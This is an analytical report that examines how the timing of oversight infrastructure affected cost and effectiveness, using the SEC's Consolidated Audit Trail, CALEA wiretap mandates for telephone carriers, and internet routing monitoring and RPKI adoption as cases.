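The SEC ordered the exchanges to reach an agreement. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own CAT, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges under common ownership hold 21 of the 27 votes. The other six members are independent of one another, so there are only ten separate owners. Even so few owners took years to agree on a plan, and then several more to agree on how to pay for it.

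Brokers have no vote on the operating committee that runs the audit trail. They can sit on an advisory committee, but Citadel says the exchanges are free to ignore that committee's recommendations and have done so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't allow outsiders to vote on operating committees of this kind, so the SEC can't fix the problem by giving brokers voting seats.

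At first the exchanges paid all of CAT's bills by lending it money. They proposed and withdrew several plans for charging brokers before the SEC approved one in September 2023. That plan split the cost equally among the exchanges, the brokers acting for buyers and the brokers acting for sellers. Brokers would pay two-thirds of a budget they could not vote on, and the exchanges would have less reason to economise, especially as they could try to pass their own third on to brokers too.

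In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's approval of this scheme. By the SEC's account, the judges faulted the agency for not explaining why it had let the exchanges pass on their share, and for leaving CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. They did not object to the division into thirds. CAT stopped sending invoices to brokers that November and drew on its reserves.

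The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. It keeps the three equal shares but bars the exchanges from creating a new fee to pass their share directly to brokers. It also stops CAT from billing brokers after 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. Within days the American Securities Association, a trade group that had won the 2025 case, returned to the same court.

SIFMA's *Recommendations on Reforms to the Consolidated Audit Trail* argues that CAT's builders gave too little attention to the total cost, partly because they faced financial repercussions, and that CAT collects far more than an effective audit trail needs. It blames some of the excess on demands from SEC staff. If SIFMA is right about the pressure on the builders, the delays indirectly added to the cost, because an exchange facing penalties for missing a deadline would care more about finishing than about saving money.

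### Removing customers' names

The original plan would have put the names and other personal details of millions of investors in the database. The SEC began to relax this requirement in March 2020, when it let the exchanges leave out individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it removed the remaining requirements to collect customer details and allowed the exchanges to delete what they already held.

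CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one trader across several brokers without knowing who the trader is. To get a name, they have to ask the brokers, usually through an electronic blue sheet request. CAT was supposed to reduce the need for these requests, but the SEC made 5,109 of them in 2024, up from 3,722 in 2014. It expects the number to rise further now that CAT holds no names.

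The American Securities Association calls CAT a "honeypot" for hackers and an instrument of warrantless surveillance. In July 2026 it cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files to argue that personal data would always be at risk, as Randall reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026). CAT's designers chose to collect information that the SEC later decided it could do without, and the exchanges paid to build and run a system to hold it. Starting earlier would not have prevented that mistake and might have made it more likely, because the designers would have had fewer large data thefts to learn from.

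### The argument over CAT's future

The SEC's concept release of April 2026 reopened nearly every question about CAT, including whether to replace it, and drew hundreds of comments. In August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced plans to restructure CAT, according to *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). Atkins had earlier said that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

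On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and take over CAT itself, as Randall reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Congress would fund it through the SEC's budget. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same information, but directly to the SEC or a body it chose. The proposal would also require most of the clocks that firms use to time their records to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

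Much of the industry had supported public funding earlier in the year, including SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and several other firms and exchanges. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames the present funding and governance for insular decisions and large overruns. On this view, the SEC would think harder about what it needed to collect if it had to defend the cost to Congress each year.

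CAT's defenders emphasize what regulators would lose without it. Better Markets (2025) cites its own earlier paper, which called CAT "a long overdue transparency and accountability measure". The SEC says that no other source gives regulators order-level information across markets, and investigators use that information to look for spoofing. Neither argument includes an estimate of the value of the harm CAT has prevented, so they don't establish that it is worth $156 million a year. But the SEC's proposal would keep most of the reporting, even though the agency's chair is one of the harshest critics of CAT's cost.

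CAT has itself become load-bearing, because OATS is gone and regulators have no adequate fallback. In March 2026 the SEC said that running CAT without reliable funding could be destabilising. This helps explain why the SEC is now changing CAT's owner and funding while leaving the reporting system largely unchanged.

### How much of the cost came from starting late?

An early system would have had to handle the same growth in trading. In the options markets alone, quotes on a typical day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025. Equipment from 1996 might also have been harder to expand than the cloud computing that CAT rents.

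The governance problems didn't depend much on when the audit trail was built either. The SEC could have given the job to a committee of exchanges in 1996, or kept it for itself in 2012. The committee had trouble controlling costs, but the SEC shares the blame because it wrote or approved many of the requirements it has since relaxed.

The daily work of matching order numbers and converting formats is the clearest result of starting late. Cloud computing makes up between 66% and 75% of CAT's running costs, but the SEC's published breakdown doesn't separate matching and conversion from storage and searches. A common identifier would have reduced the matching but not the number of messages to store. So an earlier start could have saved anywhere from a small fraction of the cloud bill to a substantial part of it.

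Besides the expense of the central database, each broker had to pay to connect its own trading systems to CAT. Starting late should have added most to this part of the expense, because those systems were already in use and differed from firm to firm. Citadel and SIFMA asked the SEC for new surveys of what firms spend on reporting. The SEC did not conduct them for its March 2026 order, reasoning that a new funding scheme would not change those costs.

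## What happened when digital telephone networks had to be made open to wiretaps?

In 1994 Congress ordered US telephone carriers to open their networks to court-ordered wiretaps, with different rules for old and new equipment. Five carriers later told federal auditors, for a report published in 2006, that all of their newer switches complied but only 39% of their older ones did. Carriers could wait for the government to pay for the older switches, which probably explains most of the gap, so the gap is not strong evidence that oversight is cheaper to install early.

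### Why digital switching threatened wiretaps

Wiretapping was once simple. Each telephone had its own pair of wires, and police could listen in with alligator clips and a headphone, according to Washington Technology's 1995 press report *Costs May Foil Wiretap Bill*.

Digital networks moved much of the useful information from those wires into the *switch*, the telephone company's machine for connecting calls, by then a specialised computer. If a suspect told the switch to forward incoming calls to another number, the calls never reached the wires that police were tapping. Mobile callers could also pass from one company's network to another's mid-conversation.

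The industry had changed too. Until 1984, AT&T set the standards for the US telephone system and made or approved its equipment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study for Congress. An antitrust settlement then split off AT&T's regional companies, and each chose its own technology and timetable, so the police could no longer work through one company. An interception standard would probably have been easier to introduce before 1984, but AT&T's monopoly would have helped at least as much as the early date.

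The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hampered surveillance. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report on the bill, sorts them by type. The most common problem, in 54 cases, was that mobile networks could not handle enough taps at once, while only ten cases involved call forwarding.

Outsiders couldn't check these cases because the FBI had shared the details on condition that they stayed private. In *Testimony of Roy Neel* (1997), Neel told Congress on behalf of the local telephone companies that the police had never named a case in which a wireline carrier failed to carry out a court-ordered wiretap. Although Neel had conceded in 1994 that some new services would probably defeat wiretaps, the harm from missing oversight was poorly documented from the start.

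The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the carriers were mostly willing to help but wouldn't spend money on the problem unless a law also bound their competitors.

### What the law required and who had to pay

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) gave carriers until October 1998 to prepare for wiretaps. On receiving a court order, a carrier had to be able to isolate one customer's calls and identify the numbers at the other end. It also had to deliver the calls and numbers to the police at another location without the customer noticing. The numbers alone would let police observe whom the customer was in contact with, but the contents of the calls would reveal much more.

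Congress limited the FBI's control over how carriers did this. Industry bodies would write the technical standards, and a carrier that followed a published standard counted as compliant. Anyone who thought a standard was inadequate could complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry. The law allowed only the carrier's own staff, not the police, to switch on a tap. Internet providers, email services and private networks did not have to build in any means of interception.

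The government could pay to modify equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If it didn't agree to pay, the equipment counted as compliant under the U.S. Code until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to modify anything newer, unless the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable".

This date fell about ten weeks after the law passed and almost three years before anyone published a standard. Neel pointed out that a switch installed in 1997 was therefore no more capable of CALEA interception than one from 1994. The industry argued that the exemption should also cover models designed before 1995 but installed later. The FBI disagreed, and a court ruled for the government in 2000.

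Nobody had defined "significant upgrade" either. Carriers had installed new software on nearly every switch since 1995, so a strict definition would have ended the grandfathering exemption almost everywhere and left the carriers to pay. Congress had included the exemption partly to win the industry's cooperation, but it became another source of dispute. The FBI was still consulting on the definition in October 2001.

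### Estimating the cost

The early estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Three of those below come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). The lowest comes from CyberWire Dispatch (1994), a newsletter hostile to the bill, and the highest comes from a lawyer quoted in Washington Technology. The 1997 figure comes from Neel's testimony.

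| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | FBI director, on television | $300m |
| Before the law passed | FBI director | $500m to $1bn |
| Before the law passed | Telephone industry | $3bn to $5bn |
| 1995 | Richard Marks, technology lawyer | $5bn to $10bn |
| 1997 | Neel, for local telephone companies | $2bn |
| 1998 and 1999 | Telephone industry | $1.3bn |

These figures don't all cover the same work. Marks included the next generation of telephone equipment, for example, while Neel estimated the cost of a retrofit. The $500 million that Congress authorised was a compromise, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the estimates on both sides generally lacked a formal engineering analysis. Nobody could do one until the FBI said how many taps each network had to handle at once.

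Officials in the first Bush administration also criticized the FBI's estimate of the benefits. In 1992 they complained that the bureau had assumed police would lose every wiretap without the bill, according to memos that CyberWire Dispatch obtained.

Observers told Washington Technology that the costs would be manageable if engineers changed future networks during the "low-cost design phase", but the article gives no figures to support this.

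The FBI eventually spent most of the money on software licences. Instead of paying thousands of carriers separately, it bought the licences from five manufacturers whose equipment served over 90% of US telephone lines. The manufacturers had asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. The FBI could therefore have the software developed and distributed through five companies, though each carrier still had to activate it. The auditors could not tell whether the price was reasonable, because the manufacturers refused to provide adequate cost data.

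### Ten years of argument over standards

The industry published its interception standard in December 1997, over the FBI's objections. The bureau wanted nine more capabilities, such as hearing the other parties to a suspect's conference call while the suspect was on hold. The carriers replied that the law did not entitle the police to all of them. Privacy groups thought even the industry's standard gave the police too much information, because it could reveal roughly where a mobile phone was.

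In 1999 the FCC ordered carriers to provide six of the nine disputed capabilities. The industry sued, and in 2000 the court sent four of the six back to the FCC, which reaffirmed all six in April 2002. Qwest, a carrier that wanted more time to comply, estimated that the published standard already supplied about 95% of the required capabilities, which means the four-year dispute was over the other 5%.

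One carrier told the auditors that the FBI should have accepted a basic standard and added to it later. The FBI blamed the law for giving the industry the leading role, which left the bureau with a single vote on each standards committee. The late start made the dispute more expensive because carriers kept installing switches without the wiretap capability while it lasted, though starting earlier would not have removed these conflicts of interest.

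### Comparing old and new switches

By 2006 the government had spent over $450 million. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated the interception software on only 10% to 20% of wireline switches, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. For mobile networks, it estimated 50% of the older switches and 90% of the newer ones.

These estimates are rough. The FBI had given auditors the same percentages two years earlier. The five wireline carriers in the 2006 audit reported a total of 2,909 compliant switches, about 20% of all wireline switches in the FBI's 2004 count. Either hardly any other carrier had activated the software or the FBI's estimate was too low.

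The five carriers, which the auditors did not name, gave these figures:

| Carrier | Older switches | Older switches that complied | Newer switches, all of which complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 113 |
| C | Not known | Not known | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) | 1,285 (100%) |

Carrier B had converted all of its older switches, so their age did not make the job impossible. Carrier A, which had converted none, accounts for three-quarters of the unconverted switches in the table. Excluding Carrier A, 73% of older switches complied. The carriers with unconverted switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay before starting or finishing the work. The law counted those switches as compliant in the meantime, so the carriers had little reason to hurry.

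The newer switches are also a poor example of early installation, because many probably went into service before any interception software existed and had to be retrofitted. If so, the 100% figure partly measures how well carriers retrofitted switches when the law made them responsible for it. The carriers also reported these figures themselves, and they had more reason to exaggerate where the law required compliance.

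The 2004 audit offers a somewhat fairer comparison. The FBI had by then bought software for both old and new switches, and it counted how many switches held a copy, whether or not the carrier had activated it. On wireline networks, 39% of older switches and 51% of newer ones had the software, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 61. On mobile networks there was no gap, with 85% in each group. The payment rule could still have affected these figures, because carriers had little reason to load software they didn't intend to activate. But the figures suggest that a switch's age made much less difference than the 2006 table implies.

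### What each switch cost

In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers a total of $4.5 million to activate the software on 1,825 older switches, or about $2,500 each. The licences had cost far more, about $27,000 a switch if the $450 million is spread over the roughly 16,800 switches in the FBI's 2004 count. However, the FBI had refused to cover some of the activation expenses that carriers claimed. Another carrier asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified.

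Two carriers reported spending much more to the auditors, one nearly $24,000 a switch for 747 switches and the other more than $33,000 a switch for 222. Carrier B's 634 older and 113 newer switches add up to 747, and carrier E had 222 newer switches. If those are the carriers, the one with mostly older switches paid less per switch, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, nobody audited the figures, and the auditors warned against comparing them because the networks differed greatly in size and equipment.

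An earlier start could have saved more on the software. Manufacturers had to write it for switch models already in use, and Neel reported estimates of $240 million to $620 million for the three main wireline models alone. But nobody seems to have estimated what the same functions would have cost in a switch designed to include them, as engineers have done for some other kinds of equipment. Without that estimate, we can't tell from CALEA how much the late start added to the engineering cost.

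### What the delay did to investigations

Where the new capability worked, police could start a tap within a day. Before, they had to send someone to the switch and sometimes waited weeks for data. But a tap with CALEA features cost them about $2,200, compared with $250 for a traditional one, and some agencies couldn't afford it.

Meanwhile, suspects had moved to mobile phones. In 2004, 88% of authorised wiretaps involved portable devices. Four wireline carriers said that from under 1% to about 6% of the intercept orders they received needed CALEA features. The auditors asked the FBI to reconsider spending its remaining $45 million on wireline switches, and Congress took back more than $40 million in 2007. Slow progress on old switches mattered less than expected because the calls police wanted to hear were moving to mobile networks.

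The FBI also gave the auditors 23 examples of failed wiretaps, none of them on a wireline network. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service on mobile phones that some carriers had launched without a means of interception. These examples are better evidence for installing wiretap access early than the comparison of old and new switches is, though the FBI chose them.

Some switches had the software installed but still could not deliver a wiretap. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) describes a voluntary FBI survey from December 2005, in which carriers reported that 1,530 of 3,858 switches could not deliver a compliant tap. On 1,210 of those, the software was installed and active, but the carrier hadn't trained its staff to use it or had otherwise not made it available to the police.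 Oversight tools that people seldom use can stop working in practice, no matter when the operator installed them.

### Internet telephony and broadband

Congress had left internet services out of CALEA in 1994, when few people made calls over the internet. By 2005 about 3 million US residential customers did. That August, at the request of the Justice Department and other agencies, the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. It reasoned that these services were replacing the telephone services the law already covered.

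The FCC set a deadline of 14 May 2007 and confirmed in 2006 that providers would have to pay. Civil liberties groups, libraries and technology companies challenged the extension, but a federal appeals court upheld it in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

Providers could hire an outside company to handle interception. One internet telephone company told the auditors it would pay about $100,000 for development, up to $15,000 a month, and $2,000 for each tap, plus its own programmers' time. Another was working with the FBI to build interception into a service it was still testing.

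Internet telephony was therefore a fairly early case, unlike broadband, which was already widespread. The FCC allowed about 18 months for a change that had taken more than a decade on the older network. But regulators had already settled many of the arguments about what the law required, and the services ran largely on software, so the early start probably wasn't the only reason for the faster timetable. The deadline also doesn't show how many providers met it, and the FBI still considered the standards for internet traffic deficient.

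### When intruders use the means of listening

The strongest objection to CALEA is that spies and criminals can also use the wiretapping systems that carriers build for the police. Marc Rotenberg, who directed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned in 1995 that the law would encourage illegal eavesdropping by "industrial spies and bad cops". Congress had tried to prevent abuse by requiring a carrier's employee to switch on each tap, but this does not protect a network if outsiders can take over the equipment.

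In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly listened to the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister and several ministers. They did this by taking control of interception functions in switches that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). They explain that Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's full interception package, but a software upgrade had included the functions that copy calls. Vodafone still lacked the management system, which would have let staff compare active taps with authorised ones.

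Vodafone had also failed to keep some of the access records that might have helped identify the intruders. The Athens case supports the objection to built-in wiretapping, but it also shows why an operator needs to record who uses its most sensitive functions.

A larger case came to light in the United States in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied some information that US authorities had requested under court orders. China denied involvement.

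Officials have not publicly shown that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, so a break-in could have exposed those even without CALEA. But interception systems hold information about whom the authorities are watching, which is especially valuable to a foreign spy service.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The ruling relied on the same section that requires a carrier employee to activate each wiretap. The FCC also proposed requiring carriers to certify every year that they had a plan for managing security risks. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, argued that Salt Typhoon had exposed weaknesses that called for an enforceable duty.

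The FCC withdrew the ruling that November by two votes to one, under a new chair, Brendan Carr. The majority argued that the FCC had misread a narrow provision about interception on a carrier's own premises. They also said that the ruling gave carriers no clear standard to meet and that carriers had since strengthened their security voluntarily. Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that nobody could enforce voluntary promises and that the FCC was giving up its main response to the attack without a replacement.

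The majority's legal argument may be right, but it leaves the practical problem unsolved. Congress required a capability that hostile governments want to exploit, and 30 years later the regulators could not agree whether the same law required carriers to defend the whole network around it. Neel's 1997 cost breakdown covered software, testing and installation but had no separate item for keeping spies out. That expense lasts as long as the capability does, so installing the capability early means paying for its defense sooner. A hurried retrofit could be less secure than an original design, but neither Athens nor Salt Typhoon lets us compare the two.

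### Central access or separate records

The security risk depends heavily on what the oversight system can do. An intruder who takes over a live interception system can choose new targets and listen to their conversations from then on. One who steals an operator's records of who contacted whom learns only about past contacts by that operator's customers. The risk from a central database of every operator's records is in between, because an intruder can't use it to listen to anyone, but a single break-in could expose the customers of every operator.

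Separate records can still be stolen. Salt Typhoon stole call records from the carriers themselves, and a large carrier holds records on millions of people. A small operator may also protect its records less well than a well-funded central body would. Operators can reduce the damage by recording less, deleting records sooner and storing customers' names elsewhere, as the SEC eventually decided to do with its stock market audit trail.

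Keeping records separate also makes them harder to combine, as stock market investigators found before that audit trail existed. A shared trace identifier would solve much of this problem, and each operator could still keep its own records and release them only in response to a lawful request.

A shared identifier needs to be in place early, because every party has to carry it and it is hard to add once many systems are in use. A central database can come later, if investigators find that separate records are too slow, and live access to contents can wait until someone has shown that records are not enough. Each operator should also log every use of its oversight system, and someone outside the team that runs the system should check the log. In Athens, such a check might have revealed the unauthorised taps.

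## Why has internet routing been easier to watch than to secure?

Volunteers built a public record of internet routes, though no regulator required networks to keep one and no statute funded it. The larger of its two main archives now costs less than €1 million a year. In 2000, the year that archive begins, engineers published a way to stop false routes, but many networks still accept them. Both efforts started about a decade after the routing protocol, so a late start can't explain why monitoring succeeded so much sooner than security.

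### How a false route spreads

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to announce to one another which addresses they can reach.

Suppose network A holds a block of 1,024 addresses and connects to network B, which also connects to network C. A announces to B that it can reach the block. B adds its own network number to the path and announces to C that the path runs through B to A. C then sends traffic for those addresses to B, which forwards it to A.

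Nothing in this exchange proves that A holds the addresses or that the path is real. C could announce A's block to B as its own, and B would have to choose between two announcements it can't check. If C announced only 256 of the addresses, B would choose C's route for those addresses, because routers prefer the route to the smaller block. An engineer at C who mistypes a setting can send exactly the same messages as someone trying to steal traffic.

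On 17 August 2022, thieves used a false route to steal from customers of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells internet address data, describes the theft. Using a British hosting company's network number, the thieves announced a block of 256 of Amazon's addresses, including those of servers that directed visitors to Celer's website. Routers preferred the thieves' block because it was smaller than Amazon's, which contained about two million addresses. The false route lasted almost two and a half hours. Some visitors reached a fake website, and the thieves took about $235,000.

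The thieves had also put one of Amazon's own network numbers at the end of the path, as if Amazon had originated the route and the hosting company had passed it on. This defeated the main defence networks had adopted by then.

### Collecting routes from volunteers

A *route collector* is a computer that connects to a network's router as if it were a neighbour and stores the announcements it receives. It carries no traffic, so nobody loses their connection if it fails. The two best-known collections are RouteViews, at the University of Oregon, and the Routing Information Service (RIS), run by the RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. The RIS archive goes back to 2000 and RouteViews to 2001, according to a presentation by Hernandez.

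Operators originally wanted the collectors for troubleshooting, to see how other networks reached their own. *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms* (Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers and security teams came to depend on them too. By December 2023, RIS was receiving routes from 1,537 routers and RouteViews from 1,130. Together they receive routes directly from only 1.1% of all networks and 5.9% of those that carry traffic for others. Coverage has barely changed in two decades because the internet has grown as fast as the collections have.

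Such a small share is useful only because BGP routers pass on the routes they learn, so a collector connected to C would also record A's announcement. A thief who wants to attract traffic from far away has to let the false route spread, which makes it more likely to reach a collector.

But a router passes on only the route it prefers, and networks often keep routes from direct links with one another private. Alfroy and colleagues estimated what the collectors miss by simulating small internets of 1,000 to 6,000 networks, with collectors listening to a random share of them. The median results were:

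| | Collectors hear from 1% of networks | Collectors hear from 50% of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between equals that collectors see | 16% | 90% |
| Failures on those links that they can locate | 10% | 95% |
| False routes like the Celer one that they miss | 24% | 4% |

These figures are rough. Real volunteers are not a random sample, and on a map trimmed down from the real internet, the collectors missed 16% of the false routes instead of 24%. But a comparison with real data also points to large gaps. A private service that collects data from about 1,000 routers recorded 192,000 links between networks that the public collectors had missed, and it missed 401,000 that they had recorded.

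RIPE NCC's *Activity Plan and Budget 2026* (2025) allots about €950,000 to RIS for 2026, up from €850,000 the year before. That is about €42 of each member's €1,800 annual fee. The National Science Foundation (2013) granted RouteViews $797,255 over four years, or about $200,000 a year, to expand its collection and make it easier to use. This was probably not RouteViews' whole budget.

The stock market's audit trail costs more than 100 times as much as RIS, mostly because it records far more messages. In late 2023 each router was sending the collectors about 28,000 updates an hour, which works out to roughly 380 billion a year across RIS. At the 2026 budget, RIS costs about €2.50 per million updates, more than the roughly $1 per million messages that the audit trail cost in 2025.

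Even so, storage limits how far the collectors can grow. Each new volunteer adds data, and each existing one sends more every year. Alfroy and colleagues report that the RIPE NCC removed the volunteer form from its website to hold down costs, and now looks for volunteers mainly in countries where its coverage is thinnest. They built a collector that discards updates that duplicate others, typically over 90% of the data. Holterbach, Alfroy and colleagues say in *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms*, a shorter account of the project, that a network can join in five minutes.

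Collectors have two other limits that more volunteers would not remove. They record what networks announce, not where traffic goes. They also can't tell a false route from an unusual but legitimate one without a reliable list of who may announce what. Monitoring tools depend on such lists, but operators maintain them inconsistently, according to *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026).

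### Signing who may announce an address

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides a list of this kind that outsiders can check. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, approved it in 2012. For A's block it works like this:

1. The registry responsible for A's addresses issues A a certificate for the block.
2. A signs a *Route Origin Authorization* (ROA) and publishes it. The ROA names the network that may announce the block and can set a limit on how finely that network may divide it.
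3. B runs software that downloads every published ROA, checks the signatures and gives B's routers a plain list of blocks and authorised networks.
4. When an announcement arrives, B's router compares it with the list. The announcement is valid if it matches a ROA. It is invalid if a ROA covers the block but names a different network or doesn't allow such a small piece. If no ROA covers the block, its status is unknown.

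B can then reject invalid routes (usually called filtering), use them only as a last resort, or ignore the label.

A Route Origin Authorization (ROA) is a signed record of which network may announce a block of internet addresses. Filtering is when networks reject routes that conflict with these records. Signing a ROA is closer to observability than to enforcement, because it helps observers recognise a false route even if no network rejects it.

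If C announces A's block as its own, B can now see that the route is invalid. But if C puts A's number at the end of the path, the route looks valid, because the check covers only the last network. The Celer thieves did this with Amazon's number. Amazon's ROA also allowed pieces as small as 256 addresses, which made the theft easier.

### How many networks sign and filter

For several years after 2012, hardly anyone used RPKI. *RPKI* (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024) counts around a dozen internet providers trying it in 2013, mainly in test installations. Large networks began to adopt it seriously in 2018.

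By 2024, ROAs covered about half of the addresses that networks announced, according to *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?* (Wolff, 2024). *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption* (Testart and Wolff, 2025) reports that in August 2025 they covered 56% of announced blocks under IPv4, the older addressing system, and 59% under IPv6. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, puts valid routes at 60.3% early in 2026. Ipregistry cites a count of 67.4% of all announced blocks on 29 June 2026. These counts use somewhat different methods, so the pace of growth is approximate.

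The fastest increase was in China. Kentik, a company that monitors network traffic, reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that the share of Chinese routes with a ROA rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. China's national registry published the ROAs for the country's main providers, and a single ROA grew from 69 authorisations to almost 20,000. Although China had one of the world's largest installed bases, it signed most of its routes in under four months because one body could act for many networks.

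Filtering is harder to measure. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no filtering and only 12.3% had full protection. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) describes an experiment that can also show who does the filtering. The researchers announce their own test addresses, then publish a ROA that makes the announcement invalid, but show it to only one set of checking software at a time. A network that loses contact with the test addresses is probably using that software to filter, or sits behind a provider that does. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 had protection, but only 1,127 did their own filtering.

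These counts understate the effect, because a large carrier that filters also protects the networks behind it. Almost all the largest carriers now filter, according to Testart and Wolff, and Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. The large carriers are therefore control points, although no single carrier reaches nearly everyone.

Partial filtering also changes where traffic goes. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 169.5 million paths from 1,811 networks towards invalidly announced IPv6 blocks between April and July 2026. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only towards the invalid source when an acceptable route also existed, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative. Traffic from a network that filters can still go to the wrong place because the next network along the path may not filter, and the first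 network's routing tables won't show this.

Many invalid routes are not attacks. On 30 June 2026, Tian and colleagues found 3,838 IPv6 blocks with invalid routes. For two-thirds of them, the same network was also announcing a larger block that contained the same addresses and violated no ROA, which suggests a mistake in the ROA or a deliberate routing choice more than theft. Rejecting such routes can divert legitimate traffic or cut it off. When North Korea introduced a ROA for its four blocks of addresses, an error in it took the whole country offline, according to Kentik. A mistake in a route collector's records would not have cut off the country's traffic.

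### Why hardly anyone signs the whole path

BGPsec, an extension of BGP that became a standard in 2017, would have stopped the Celer trick. A would sign its announcement and name B as the recipient. B would add a second signature over the whole message, naming C. C could then check that A had sent the route to B and that B had sent it on. The Celer thieves could not have produced Amazon's signature on a message to the hosting company.

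BGPsec's chain of signatures works only if every network along the route takes part. If B doesn't use BGPsec, A's signature never reaches C in a form C can check. Servillo and colleagues conclude that partial deployment is nearly worthless and that hardly any networks have deployed BGPsec.

Suppose half of all networks, chosen at random, have adopted each scheme. Checking a ROA requires both the address holder and the network doing the checking to take part, so it works for 25% of pairs. A path signed with BGPsec that runs through four networks requires all four, so it works for about 6% of paths. At 10% adoption, the figures fall to 1% and 0.01%. Real adopters tend to be neighbours, which would improve the odds for BGPsec, but an early adopter would still gain very little.

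Ipregistry attributes BGPsec's limited adoption to the computation needed to sign at every step. Servillo and colleagues say that computing power was the main obstacle in 2011, but that modern routers can handle the cryptography and the difficulty of running these systems now matters more. Even if signing required no computation, a network whose neighbours had not adopted BGPsec would have little reason to start using it.

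A newer scheme, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), doesn't need the unbroken chain. Each network signs a list of the providers it pays to carry its traffic, and other networks reject paths that don't fit the lists. If Amazon had published a list that left out the British hosting company, networks that checked it could have rejected the Celer route. ASPA also helps against *route leaks*, in which a network passes on a genuine route to a neighbour that should not receive it. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%.

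At the start of 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published an ASPA list, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By 26 July, 2.5% had (2,229 of 87,892), according to a count relayed by Ipregistry. It is too early to know whether the growth will last, but more networks have already adopted ASPA than adopted BGPsec in nine years.

### Who gains from going first

Servillo and colleagues attribute the slow progress to a collective action problem. In *A path forward*, Clark, Testart and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that internet providers have little incentive to adopt good routing practices, because these are complex and expensive and give them hardly any advantage over competitors.

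A rival view is that there is no collective action problem, because each pair of networks benefits immediately, without waiting for the rest of the internet. If A signs its address block and one large provider starts filtering, that provider will no longer send its customers' traffic to anyone who falsely claims to be the source of A's addresses.

This describes signing today fairly well. Testart and Wolff cite a route leak in August 2023 in which fewer than 15% of the routers that feed the collectors received most of the invalid routes. An organisation that publishes a ROA now gets much of the benefit immediately, because the large carriers already filter. In 2013, when about a dozen providers were experimenting, it would have gained almost nothing. The collective action problem for origin checks has therefore shrunk as large networks have joined. It remains severe for BGPsec, because two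 networks that use it gain nothing if a network between them does not.

The 2006 adoption simulation by Chan and colleagues shows how much the first adopters matter. It measured a network's benefit from joining as the increase in the chance that one malicious network could not divert a random piece of its traffic. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted path signing first, the sharp threshold between full adoption and almost none was a gain of 2.3 percentage points.

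This threshold depended strongly on which networks adopted first. Starting with those 25 networks worked better than starting with all US government networks or all US universities, even though those groups were about ten times as large. Filtering has since spread in much the same way, from the largest carriers outwards.

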